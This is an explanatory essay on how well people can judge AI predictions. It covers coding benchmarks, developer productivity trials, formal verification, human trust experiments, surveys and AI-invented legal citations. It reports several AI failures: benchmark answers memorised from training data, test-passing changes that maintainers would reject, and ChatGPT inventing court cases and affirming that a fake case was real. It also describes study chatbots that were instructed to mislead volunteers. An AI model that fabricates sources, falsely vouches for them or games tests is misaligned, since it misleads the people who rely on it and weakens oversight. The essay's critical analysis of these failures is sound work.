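In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one required a function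 named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so the other 362 probably contain fewer faults. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These faults remained even though 93 developers had vetted the problems, with three reviewing each one.

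OpenAI's second reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Given only the problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's username pattern, including the line numbers.

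Scores kept rising anyway. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Vals AI, another independent tester, lists a top score of 97%, or 485 of 500 problems, for Claude Opus 5 as of September 1, 2026. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 faulty problems, the model passed at least 67 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's tests expect, and they may also remember the answers, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

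### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Passing tests is a proxy outcome. The people who look after a project, its maintainers, also decide whether a change belongs there. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review changes that had passed the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have turned down roughly half. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging means accepting it.)

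These were small jobs, with the original human repairs changing about 17 lines on average. But the panel had only four people, and the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor normally would.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June and reported that it produced 81% fewer false positives (bad changes that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, which grades changes using hidden tests and a maintainer's own checklist covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

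Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails one scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

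If all tasks count equally, the share of changes without a blocking fault is at least as high as the score, and probably higher. For example, a model that avoided every blocking fault on 55 of 100 tasks and earned 89% of the available points on those would score about 49%, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes.

Models that scored similarly on version 1.1 are further apart on the stricter version 2.0. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7, for example, grew from 7 points to 17. Cognition attributes part of the added difficulty to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Django's bug also occurred in more than one place. Its two username checks, one for English letters only and one for all alphabets, both contained the faulty `$`. A change that fixed only one of them would pass any test of that one.

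Cognition sells a coding agent, so it gains if buyers think ordinary benchmarks are too easy, although its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9% on this one. Its audits also show that a maintainer's approval is only a proxy for good code. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code. Maintainers are still better placed than most experts to judge, because they work with the code for years and see which changes cause trouble.

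### Time saved, or only time spent

Developers who use AI also predict that it will save them time. METR tested that prediction in a 2025 randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer.

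That slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and the developers knew their code unusually well. The misjudgement is more likely to recur, because developers who finish a task with AI can't see how long it would have taken without it. A failed test is visible on the screen, but an hour spent correcting an AI's work feels like an hour of normal work, and the resulting code may be perfectly good.

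Even a developer who kept careful records would struggle to notice a 19% slowdown, because programming tasks vary a great deal in length. If about two-thirds of them take between half and twice the typical time, then by the convention used earlier for loans, detecting the slowdown would take about 200 tasks with AI and 200 without, assigned at random. At five tasks a week, that would take a year and a half, by which time the developer would be using a different model.

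METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Among developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable and began redesigning the experiment, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit.

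### Heavy use and little trust

Far more developers use AI tools than say they trust them. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 33% trusted the accuracy of the output and 46% distrusted it. Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers the same year and found that 90% used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced.

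The two surveys used different questions, and neither used a random sample of developers. Google also sells AI coding tools. Both results predate the current models, so levels of use and trust may have changed, but the gap between them was wide in both surveys.

People can sensibly use a tool they distrust when checking its work takes less effort than doing the work themselves. A developer can ask AI for a function, run the tests, read the code and discard it if it is bad. The danger is errors that these checks miss. A developer who distrusts AI in general may still not check how the code handles a username that ends in a line break.

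### Proof instead of experience

Every check described so far relies on examples or on somebody's judgement. Formal verification relies on a mathematical proof, so it needs no outcome data or sample cases. An engineer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows.

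The specification for the username check might be that the code accepts a name if and only if it has at least one character and every character is on the permitted list. Anyone who tried to prove that the old Django pattern meets this specification would fail on names that end in a line break, and so would find the bug without having thought of it in advance.

Testing cannot match this coverage. A program that reads just eight bytes has more than 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600,000 years.

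Proving software correct used to take years of expert labour, so it was limited to a few critical programs. AI has made it much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit this work because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense. A bank can't immediately identify and reject a bad forecast of loan defaults in this way.

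Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest such project, which Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. It then had Anthropic's Claude model prove that no input could crash the program. Claude covered 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

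EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs using the libraries exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 MB. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not establish that the libraries are correct in every respect. For example, a library that decodes photographs could meet this specification and still produce the wrong colours, unless the original fuzz test checked them.

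### When the specification is wrong

A proof can't catch a mistake in the specification it relies on. Suppose a developer had specified the username check as "accept a name if it matches `^[\w.@+-]+$`". The old Django code would satisfy that specification and the proof would be valid, but the line break would still get through because the specification contains the same mistake as the code.

AI models make subtler mistakes of this kind. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a model had to translate a deliberately false statement, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal mathematics. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.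 In another study the paper cites, an AI agent wrote formal statements that the software accepted 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% of them matched the intended meaning.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also warn that a proof may be about a model of the program that differs from the program itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading models' descriptions of this kind were almost always grammatically valid but matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

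Experts make these errors too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticises an encryption library made by the company Cryspen. According to the series, part of the library's specification had computed a different function from the official standard since August 2024. The proof that the code matched this specification had been marked as assumed, although a status page listed that part as verified. Even a finished proof would not have shown that the code followed the standard. On February 12, 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the company was revising its documentation to state more precisely what it had verified.

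The software that a verified program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, with generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

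People can focus their checking on what the proof assumes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs of important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a proof checker verified. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Reading those lines is a large job, but they are only about 1/250 the length of the proofs.

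Someone who knows what the software is for still has to read the specifications. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents produced good specifications after several rounds of criticism and revision. It calls checking specifications against what people intended "perhaps the most important open problem".

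## How people's trust responds to feedback

Developers who distrust AI-written code but use it anyway have at least seen some of it fail a test. Many other people who depend on AI rarely or never find out whether its predictions were right. In experiments, people in this position mostly can't learn which systems deserve their trust, and even people who do see outcomes often draw the wrong lesson from them.

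### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with chatbots that had good or bad track records. Volunteers first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. They got about half right, no better than guessing.

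Each volunteer then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the volunteer's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the volunteer had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the volunteer had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was always wrong about it, whatever its record. Some volunteers saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

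| Experiment and fifth question | Correct answers shown | Switched: chatbot always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the chatbot with the good record much more often. Without feedback, they couldn't tell the two chatbots apart, so the record made no difference. They followed the worse one more often in the last row (48% versus 38%), but that gap could easily be chance.

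The volunteers behind the 67% figure had good reason to trust a chatbot that had been right four times out of four, but it then persuaded them to abandon a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. From the feedback, they had learned how often the chatbot had been right, but not where it would go wrong.

People's trust in a chatbot started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the chatbot gave correct answers. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, before it had any track record. In the first experiment, one chatbot was always wrong. The share of people who adopted its answer after disagreeing with it fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, as the volunteers saw its errors. The researchers found no such decline when volunteers got no feedback.

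The study's conclusion that trust in AI is lost, not gained, is slightly too strong for its data. In the third experiment, 67% of volunteers who saw the correct answers followed the accurate chatbot on the last question, compared with 38% of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Evidence that an assistant is accurate seems to raise trust, but evidence of its mistakes can change trust more because people start out so trusting.

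Volunteers also noticed problems without acting on them. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, people followed the always-wrong chatbot as often as the accurate one, even though they rated it as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In the first experiment, 61% of the people who had watched a chatbot fail four times took its advice on the fifth question, yet the group afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Some would have switched anyway, since people that unsure of an answer would change it about 40% of the time by chance. But surveys of trust may still mislead, because people can follow a machine's advice and then honestly report distrusting it.

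The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The researchers told both which answer to defend, and all volunteers saw the correct answers. After four conversations in which the AI was right, 90% of volunteers switched to its final answer, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. Poor arguments may explain why a good record didn't clearly help the human advisers. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and some defended correct answers with invented facts, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

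The researchers instructed the chatbots to mislead, whereas commercial assistants mostly err by accident and much less often. Most volunteers were psychology students with no money at stake, and each had five short conversations. They got either immediate, certain feedback or none. Nobody tested feedback that arrives a year late, as a lender's does, or that covers only the people hired, as an employer's does.

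### How far advice moves people

Switching between two answers is a crude measure of reliance. When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 40%, and then learns that the AI puts it at 80%.

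| Final forecast | Weight of advice | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | Ignored the AI |
| 60% | 0.5 | Went halfway |
| 80% | 1 | Adopted the AI's forecast |
| 90% | 1.25 | Overshot it |
| 30% | −0.25 | Moved away from it |

The measure shows only how far people move toward the advice. Someone who adopts a bad forecast scores 1, the same as someone who adopts a good one, so researchers need a separate measure of whether the advice helped.

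In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) used the weight of advice to compare two ways of increasing people's trust in AI. In two experiments, 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The AI classified about 79% of couples correctly in tests, more than people could.

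Some participants also saw a bar chart of which facts influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision whether the couple had wanted a second date. Some got both the chart and this feedback, and others got neither.

Learning the outcomes increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of the explanations was about half as large or less, and was not reliable. This weakens the common view that people distrust AI mainly because they can't see how it works.

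The extra trust barely improved the participants' estimates. Their error fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Participants who saw outcomes made more extreme adjustments. They overshot the AI's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 3%.

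Participants also reacted strongly to single outcomes. When they followed the AI but would have done better with their own first guess, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be worse. A model that is right 79% of the time will be wrong for about two couples in ten, so one more wrong answer is weak evidence about its quality.

Ahn and colleagues' choice of error measure may affect how much overshooting appears to harm performance. They paid participants by squared error, which rewards people for stating the probability they believe, but judged performance mainly by absolute error, which favours extreme forecasts. If the true chance is 70%, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. They report that their conclusions also held under squared error.

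The participants judged ten couples in under 20 minutes, and little depended on their answers. The experiments cannot show whether people's reactions would settle down after a thousand outcomes. Bar charts are also only one kind of explanation, and a better kind might have more effect.

### Seeing an algorithm fail

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists wondered why professionals ignored formulas that worked. Grove and Meehl reviewed the 136 studies mentioned earlier, in which formulas seldom did worse than clinicians. According to Ahn and colleagues, Grove and Meehl found that clinicians still rarely used formulas. That alone doesn't prove clinicians distrusted the formulas, since they may have had no quick way to do the calculations during an appointment.

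In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their bonus should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People also lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

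This seems to contradict Ahn and colleagues' finding that seeing outcomes increases reliance, but the two studies gave participants different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to commit to one forecaster, so anyone who doubted the model had to reject it completely. Ahn's participants could move their estimates part of the way towards the AI's and decide again for the next couple. A hospital deciding whether to buy a prediction system is closer to the first situation, and a doctor who sees one score among many test results is closer to the second.

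Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment supports part of the older finding. A mixed record reduced people's trust in the AI far more than their trust in the human advisers. One possible reason the researchers give is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they treat its past errors as a guide to its future ones.

### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People who can't see whether a model's predictions were right often judge them against their own opinions. According to Ahn and colleagues, Lu and Yin found that when people get little information about a model's performance, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. How well this works depends on how much the person knows.

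Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that the person and the model make their mistakes independently. If the person is right with probability p and the model with probability q, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on yes-or-no questions, an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a good model (80% right) on 74% of questions and with a useless one (50% right) on half, so the expert can soon tell them apart. A novice who is right half the time will agree with both models on half the questions, and can't tell them apart however many questions they answer. On a topic where common sense misleads, someone who is right only 30% of the time will agree with the good model on 38% of questions and with a terrible one (20% right) on 62%, so the worse model will seem better.

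Jones and colleagues had every chatbot agree with the volunteer in two of the first four conversations, so that volunteers could not judge a chatbot by how often it agreed with them. This makes their result without feedback somewhat more pessimistic than it would be in everyday life, where a person who knows a subject can catch an assistant's errors. But their volunteers would have gained little from this signal, because they were wrong 45% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident of an answer.

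People resist some false claims on their own. In the third experiment's first four conversations, which included no feedback, the chatbot changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But those who resisted did not grow warier of the chatbot. They seem to have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to trust the chatbot less for disagreeing.

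### Tasks that seem subjective

Even before people see an algorithm's results, their trust in it also depends on the kind of task. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective, such as recommending a partner or a joke, than for tasks they saw as based on facts and measurement. When the researchers described a task as more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. The four online studies and two field studies measured first choices, so they can't show whether the difference lasts once people have used the algorithm.

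In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied how correcting a system's mistakes affects users' trust in it. In one experiment, a simulated program drew boxes around objects in photographs. People who redrew incorrect boxes trusted the program less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether they believed the program was learning from them made no significant difference.

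In two further experiments, a program sorted texts by topic, and users adjusted its list of the most relevant words, a choice that is partly a matter of taste. Correcting this program did not lower their trust in it. Neither program's accuracy changed, but users of the first thought it was getting worse and users of the second thought it was getting better.

Correcting a machine may make its errors memorable when there is a right answer, but feel more like teaching it one's preferences when there isn't. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ in more than subjectivity: one used images and the others used text. If the pattern holds, a company that asks its radiologists or loan officers to correct a model's errors may get a better model that its staff trust less.

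### Gig drivers and ranges of earnings

Few researchers have followed people who use predictions to earn a living. *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 drivers who worked for apps such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A planning tool estimated what a driver could earn in each hour of the week and recommended when to work. Drivers got feedback from the work itself, because they knew by the end of the day what they had earned.

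One group saw single estimates for each hour and for the week. Another saw hourly and daily estimates. A third saw ranges, from a pessimistic figure (the 10th percentile of past earnings) to an optimistic one (the 90th). The fourth saw the same ranges worded more cautiously, describing what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" will earn.

Before using the tool, drivers who saw a range of estimated earnings trusted it more than those who saw a single estimate, at 4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers had predicted that ranges would lower trust by making the uncertainty obvious. After the drivers had used the tool, the difference was too small to be reliable. Drivers reported more trust on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated, and they were also more likely to keep using it.

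Reported trust again did not match reliance. Drivers who saw daily figures and those who saw cautiously worded ranges reported the least trust during the week, but were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers who saw single estimates.

In interviews, several drivers said they looked mostly at the optimistic figure. One lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed absurdly low. The ranges described drivers in general, so the pessimistic figure could be accurate for some drivers and still look wrong to one who knew their own usual earnings. A bank that quotes a rating grade's default rate to a single borrower can expect a similar reaction.

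The study is small, with about 13 drivers in each group, so one or two people can move an average. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished, and Chen and colleagues counted those who dropped out as not relying on the tool, although some may have just been busy. All the drivers used an app that tracks earnings, so they probably paid more attention to outcomes than most drivers do. The study can show that a display that wins trust on the first day may not keep it, but it can't show how large the effect would be among drivers in general.

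### Trust and use are different numbers

Surveys cover whole countries, but they record what people say about AI in general, whereas experiments measure what people do with one system. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, 58% of employees in 47 countries use AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trust it for work. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% use it regularly and trust is similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half use it and 40% to 48% trust it.

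These figures come from a survey of 48,340 people that the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG, so the two reports are not independent evidence. Their 2025 report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, also compares results from 17 countries with those of a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, but people in most of the 17 countries became less willing to rely on AI and saw it as less trustworthy. In Brazil, the share who felt worried about it rose from half to three-quarters.

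The researchers suggest that people have learned the technology's limits as more of them have used it. This is plausible and would fit the finding that people lose trust when they see errors. But the two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind after using AI. News coverage could have had the same effect on people who had never tried it.

Adoption is also a poor guide to trust because an employee may use AI to meet a manager's expectations, and many people use it without knowing. Half of the respondents were unaware that social media runs on AI, though 90% use social media. The gap was even wider in the developer surveys described earlier, where use far exceeded trust.

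### What the rankings follow

Attitudes also differ by use. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether AI would have a positive effect on various parts of society over the next 20 years. The table shows seven of the answers reproduced by Stanford HAI.

| Area | Public expecting a positive effect | AI experts expecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
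| School education | 24% | 61% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% |
| News | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |

Pew asked about the benefits people expect from AI, which is different from asking whether they trust it. Someone can expect AI to improve medicine and still refuse to let it diagnose them.

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at Melbourne asked people directly about their trust in AI. They randomly assigned each respondent one use: AI that generates text and images, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Random assignment makes the answers comparable, because people who care about medicine are no more likely to get the medical questions. In the team's 2022 survey, people trusted AI most in healthcare and least in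 human resources.

Medicine ranks first in both surveys, even though a medical error can kill. If people simply trusted AI less where mistakes do more harm, medicine would rank near the bottom.

Familiarity with AI is a slightly better explanation. People tend to trust AI more in countries where more people use it at work, but within the 17 countries, trust fell as use grew. Experts in Pew's survey were more hopeful than the public about every area, but ranked the areas in nearly the same order, so knowing more about AI seems to raise expectations without changing which uses look promising.

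Some evidence fits the idea that people trust AI more when its predictions are easy to check. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy et al., 2025) reports another Pew survey, in which about three in four Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Most thought it should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Weather forecasters have the best verification records of any profession described here, and hiring software has some of the worst. But healthcare is the most trusted of the uses the Melbourne team studied, even though sepsis alerts are among the hardest predictions to check, and many developers distrust code they can test within minutes.

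The public has probably never seen a table comparing any of these systems' predictions with what happened. People may be reacting to whether a task sounds like measurement, as Castelo and colleagues found, or to who runs it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that people had high confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. In their statistical model, confidence in institutions, laws and safeguards was the strongest influence on trust. A patient who trusts a hospital also trusts its software, much as people who follow a hurricane forecast trust the agency rather than the model behind it.

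That model is based on answers from a single survey, so optimistic people may simply have rated both the institutions and the AI highly. Four in five respondents said they would trust AI more if someone monitored its reliability or checked it independently. KPMG, which helped pay for the study, sells assurance services, although the university team did the research independently. The answers also don't show whether people who say a check would reassure them would read its results.

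### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent legal cases, complete with plausible names, dates and quotations. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, but some lawyers don't check.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline in New York. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers submitted a brief citing several cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. He later told the judge he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

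The fine got worldwide publicity, but the problem grew. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 decisions by November 2025 and passed 1,000 during 2026. Many involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case, but many others involve lawyers. The count is a poor measure of how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings use AI. It also leaves out fakes that the judge and the other side missed, and it grows when courts check more carefully.

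Specialised legal research tools draw their answers from real databases, which makes wholly invented cases less likely, but they still make mistakes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested leading products on more than 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than 17% of them, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database did so for 43%. Many of these errors involved real cases that did not support the claim, and such errors take longer to discover than a citation to a case that does not exist.

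In October 2025 Vals AI, an independent tester, gave three legal research tools and ChatGPT overall scores of 74% to 78% on a set of research questions. The lawyers it tested scored 69%. A tool can therefore outperform the average lawyer and still make a false statement in every few answers. A lawyer who has heard that the tool does better than lawyers may stop checking its answers for errors.

Ordinary experience can encourage the same mistake. If a tool invents one citation in 200 and each brief contains 20, about nine briefs in ten will have no invented cases. A lawyer who carefully checks the first five briefs has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. But about five of the next 50 briefs will contain an invented case. A lawyer who stops checking at that point has had prompt, accurate feedback, but too little of it to reveal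 a rare error.

The opposing side in a lawsuit gains by exposing a lawyer's fake citations, while no opponent looks for errors when a lender rejects an application or a hospital's alert system stays silent. But the opposing side finds a fake only after the lawyer has signed the brief, and may not look if it is short of money or also relies on AI. Software can compare every citation in a filing with a database before it reaches the judge, at almost no cost. That would catch cases that don't exist, but someone still has to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument.

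## What the six cases show when set side by side

Banks usually know better than lawyers how often their AI predictions fail, even though a lawyer can check a citation in two minutes and a bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted. The table compares the six cases on features that might explain differences like this one.

| Case | Feedback delay | Predictions that get an outcome | Quality of the outcome | Who sees errors | Does acting change the outcome? | How well founded confidence is now |
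|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | About 12 months | Approved loans only | Good: banks agree on what default is | Lenders see defaults; only applicants feel wrong refusals | Refusal removes it | Good for average default rates; weak for refused applicants and new kinds of lending |
| Process control | Minutes; hours for laboratory tests | Nearly all, at the settings used | Good while sensors are accurate | Operators | Yes, and the next reading shows the effect | Strong for routine running; weak for rare accidents |
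| Weather | Hours to days | Nearly all | Good; weaker where instruments are scarce | Forecasters and the public | No | Strong for storm tracks and temperature; weaker for sudden strengthening and local floods |
| Sepsis alerts | Hours to days | Nearly all, but not what would have happened without treatment | Poor: definitions differ and depend on doctors' orders | Staff see false alarms; missed cases are harder to spot | Yes, often | Fair for ranking patients with the newer model; weak for lives saved |
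| Hiring and pretrial release | Weeks to years | Only people hired or released | Good for missed court dates; poor for re-arrest and job performance | Employers and courts see bad choices, but not good people they rejected | Rejection or jail removes it; bail terms can change it | Fair for missed court dates; weak for hiring |
| AI-written software | Minutes for tests; months or years for security holes | Tested inputs only | Exact, but only for what the test checks | Developers at first; maintainers or attackers later | No | Good for tested behaviour, better for proved properties; weak for security and upkeep |

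The last column is a judgement about the evidence in the other five. Every entry in it has a stronger part and a weaker part, so a question like "Can we trust AI in banking?" is too broad to answer well.

### Credit and weather: slow feedback can be enough

An industry can earn confidence even when feedback is slow. Weather services get most outcomes within days and lenders wait about a year, but both can compare their stated probabilities with what happened. On average, European banks have erred on the side of caution, overestimating the probability of default.

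Waiting a year for results also leaves a bank with fewer of them to check its predictions against. In ten years, a weather forecaster in one city can check about 3,650 daily forecasts, while a bank gets ten yearly results for each rating grade. Adding borrowers doesn't make up for this, because one recession affects them all.

Besides the delay, credit records have two problems that weather records don't. They leave out refused applicants, and they go out of date when lenders change how they choose borrowers. The comparison therefore can't show how much of credit's weaker position comes from the delay. But lenders reached a fair understanding of their default rates despite all three problems, so delay alone doesn't prevent such an understanding.

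The length of the feedback delay may matter less than how much changes during it. Subprime lenders had moved on to worse loans before the results of earlier ones arrived, and card fraudsters can make feedback out of date even when it arrives faster.

### New weather models and old credit models: two kinds of record

The European weather centre started running its AI model daily about three years after the first strong research papers. Hurricane forecasters had good reason to rely on Google DeepMind's storm tracks after a single season. Credit scores had a much longer history, but the subprime models built on them failed.

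An industry can use its existing records to test a new model. DeepMind's model was new, but its developers could use the existing weather archive, scoring rules and rival forecasts from the start. Lenders can also test a new model on old loans, but their archive goes out of date faster because the habits of mortgage lenders have changed since 1990, while the physics of storms has not.

A new model can deserve confidence if its industry has a long archive and the past still resembles the present. None of the six industries had to judge a new model without an archive, so we cannot estimate from these cases how long that would take.

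Long experience creates a useful record only if someone compares predictions with results. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers in 44 American states to choose a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer stated the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimated their chance of achieving it. The 481 lawyers whose results the researchers obtained were overconfident overall, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail before estimating made no difference.

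Lawyers learn how their cases end, but few are likely to keep a list of the odds they gave. The researchers point out that lawyers have to show confidence to attract and keep clients, which may affect what they believe. Even the research team had trouble collecting outcomes. It started with 859 lawyers and had to drop 331 cases because their trials were moved beyond the end of the study.

### Software and process control: fast feedback with gaps

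Developers and plant operators both get results within minutes, but a passing test justifies less confidence than a steady temperature. The thermometer measures the quantity the controller regulates. A software test checks one input out of an enormous number, and provides little evidence about security or how hard the code will be to change.

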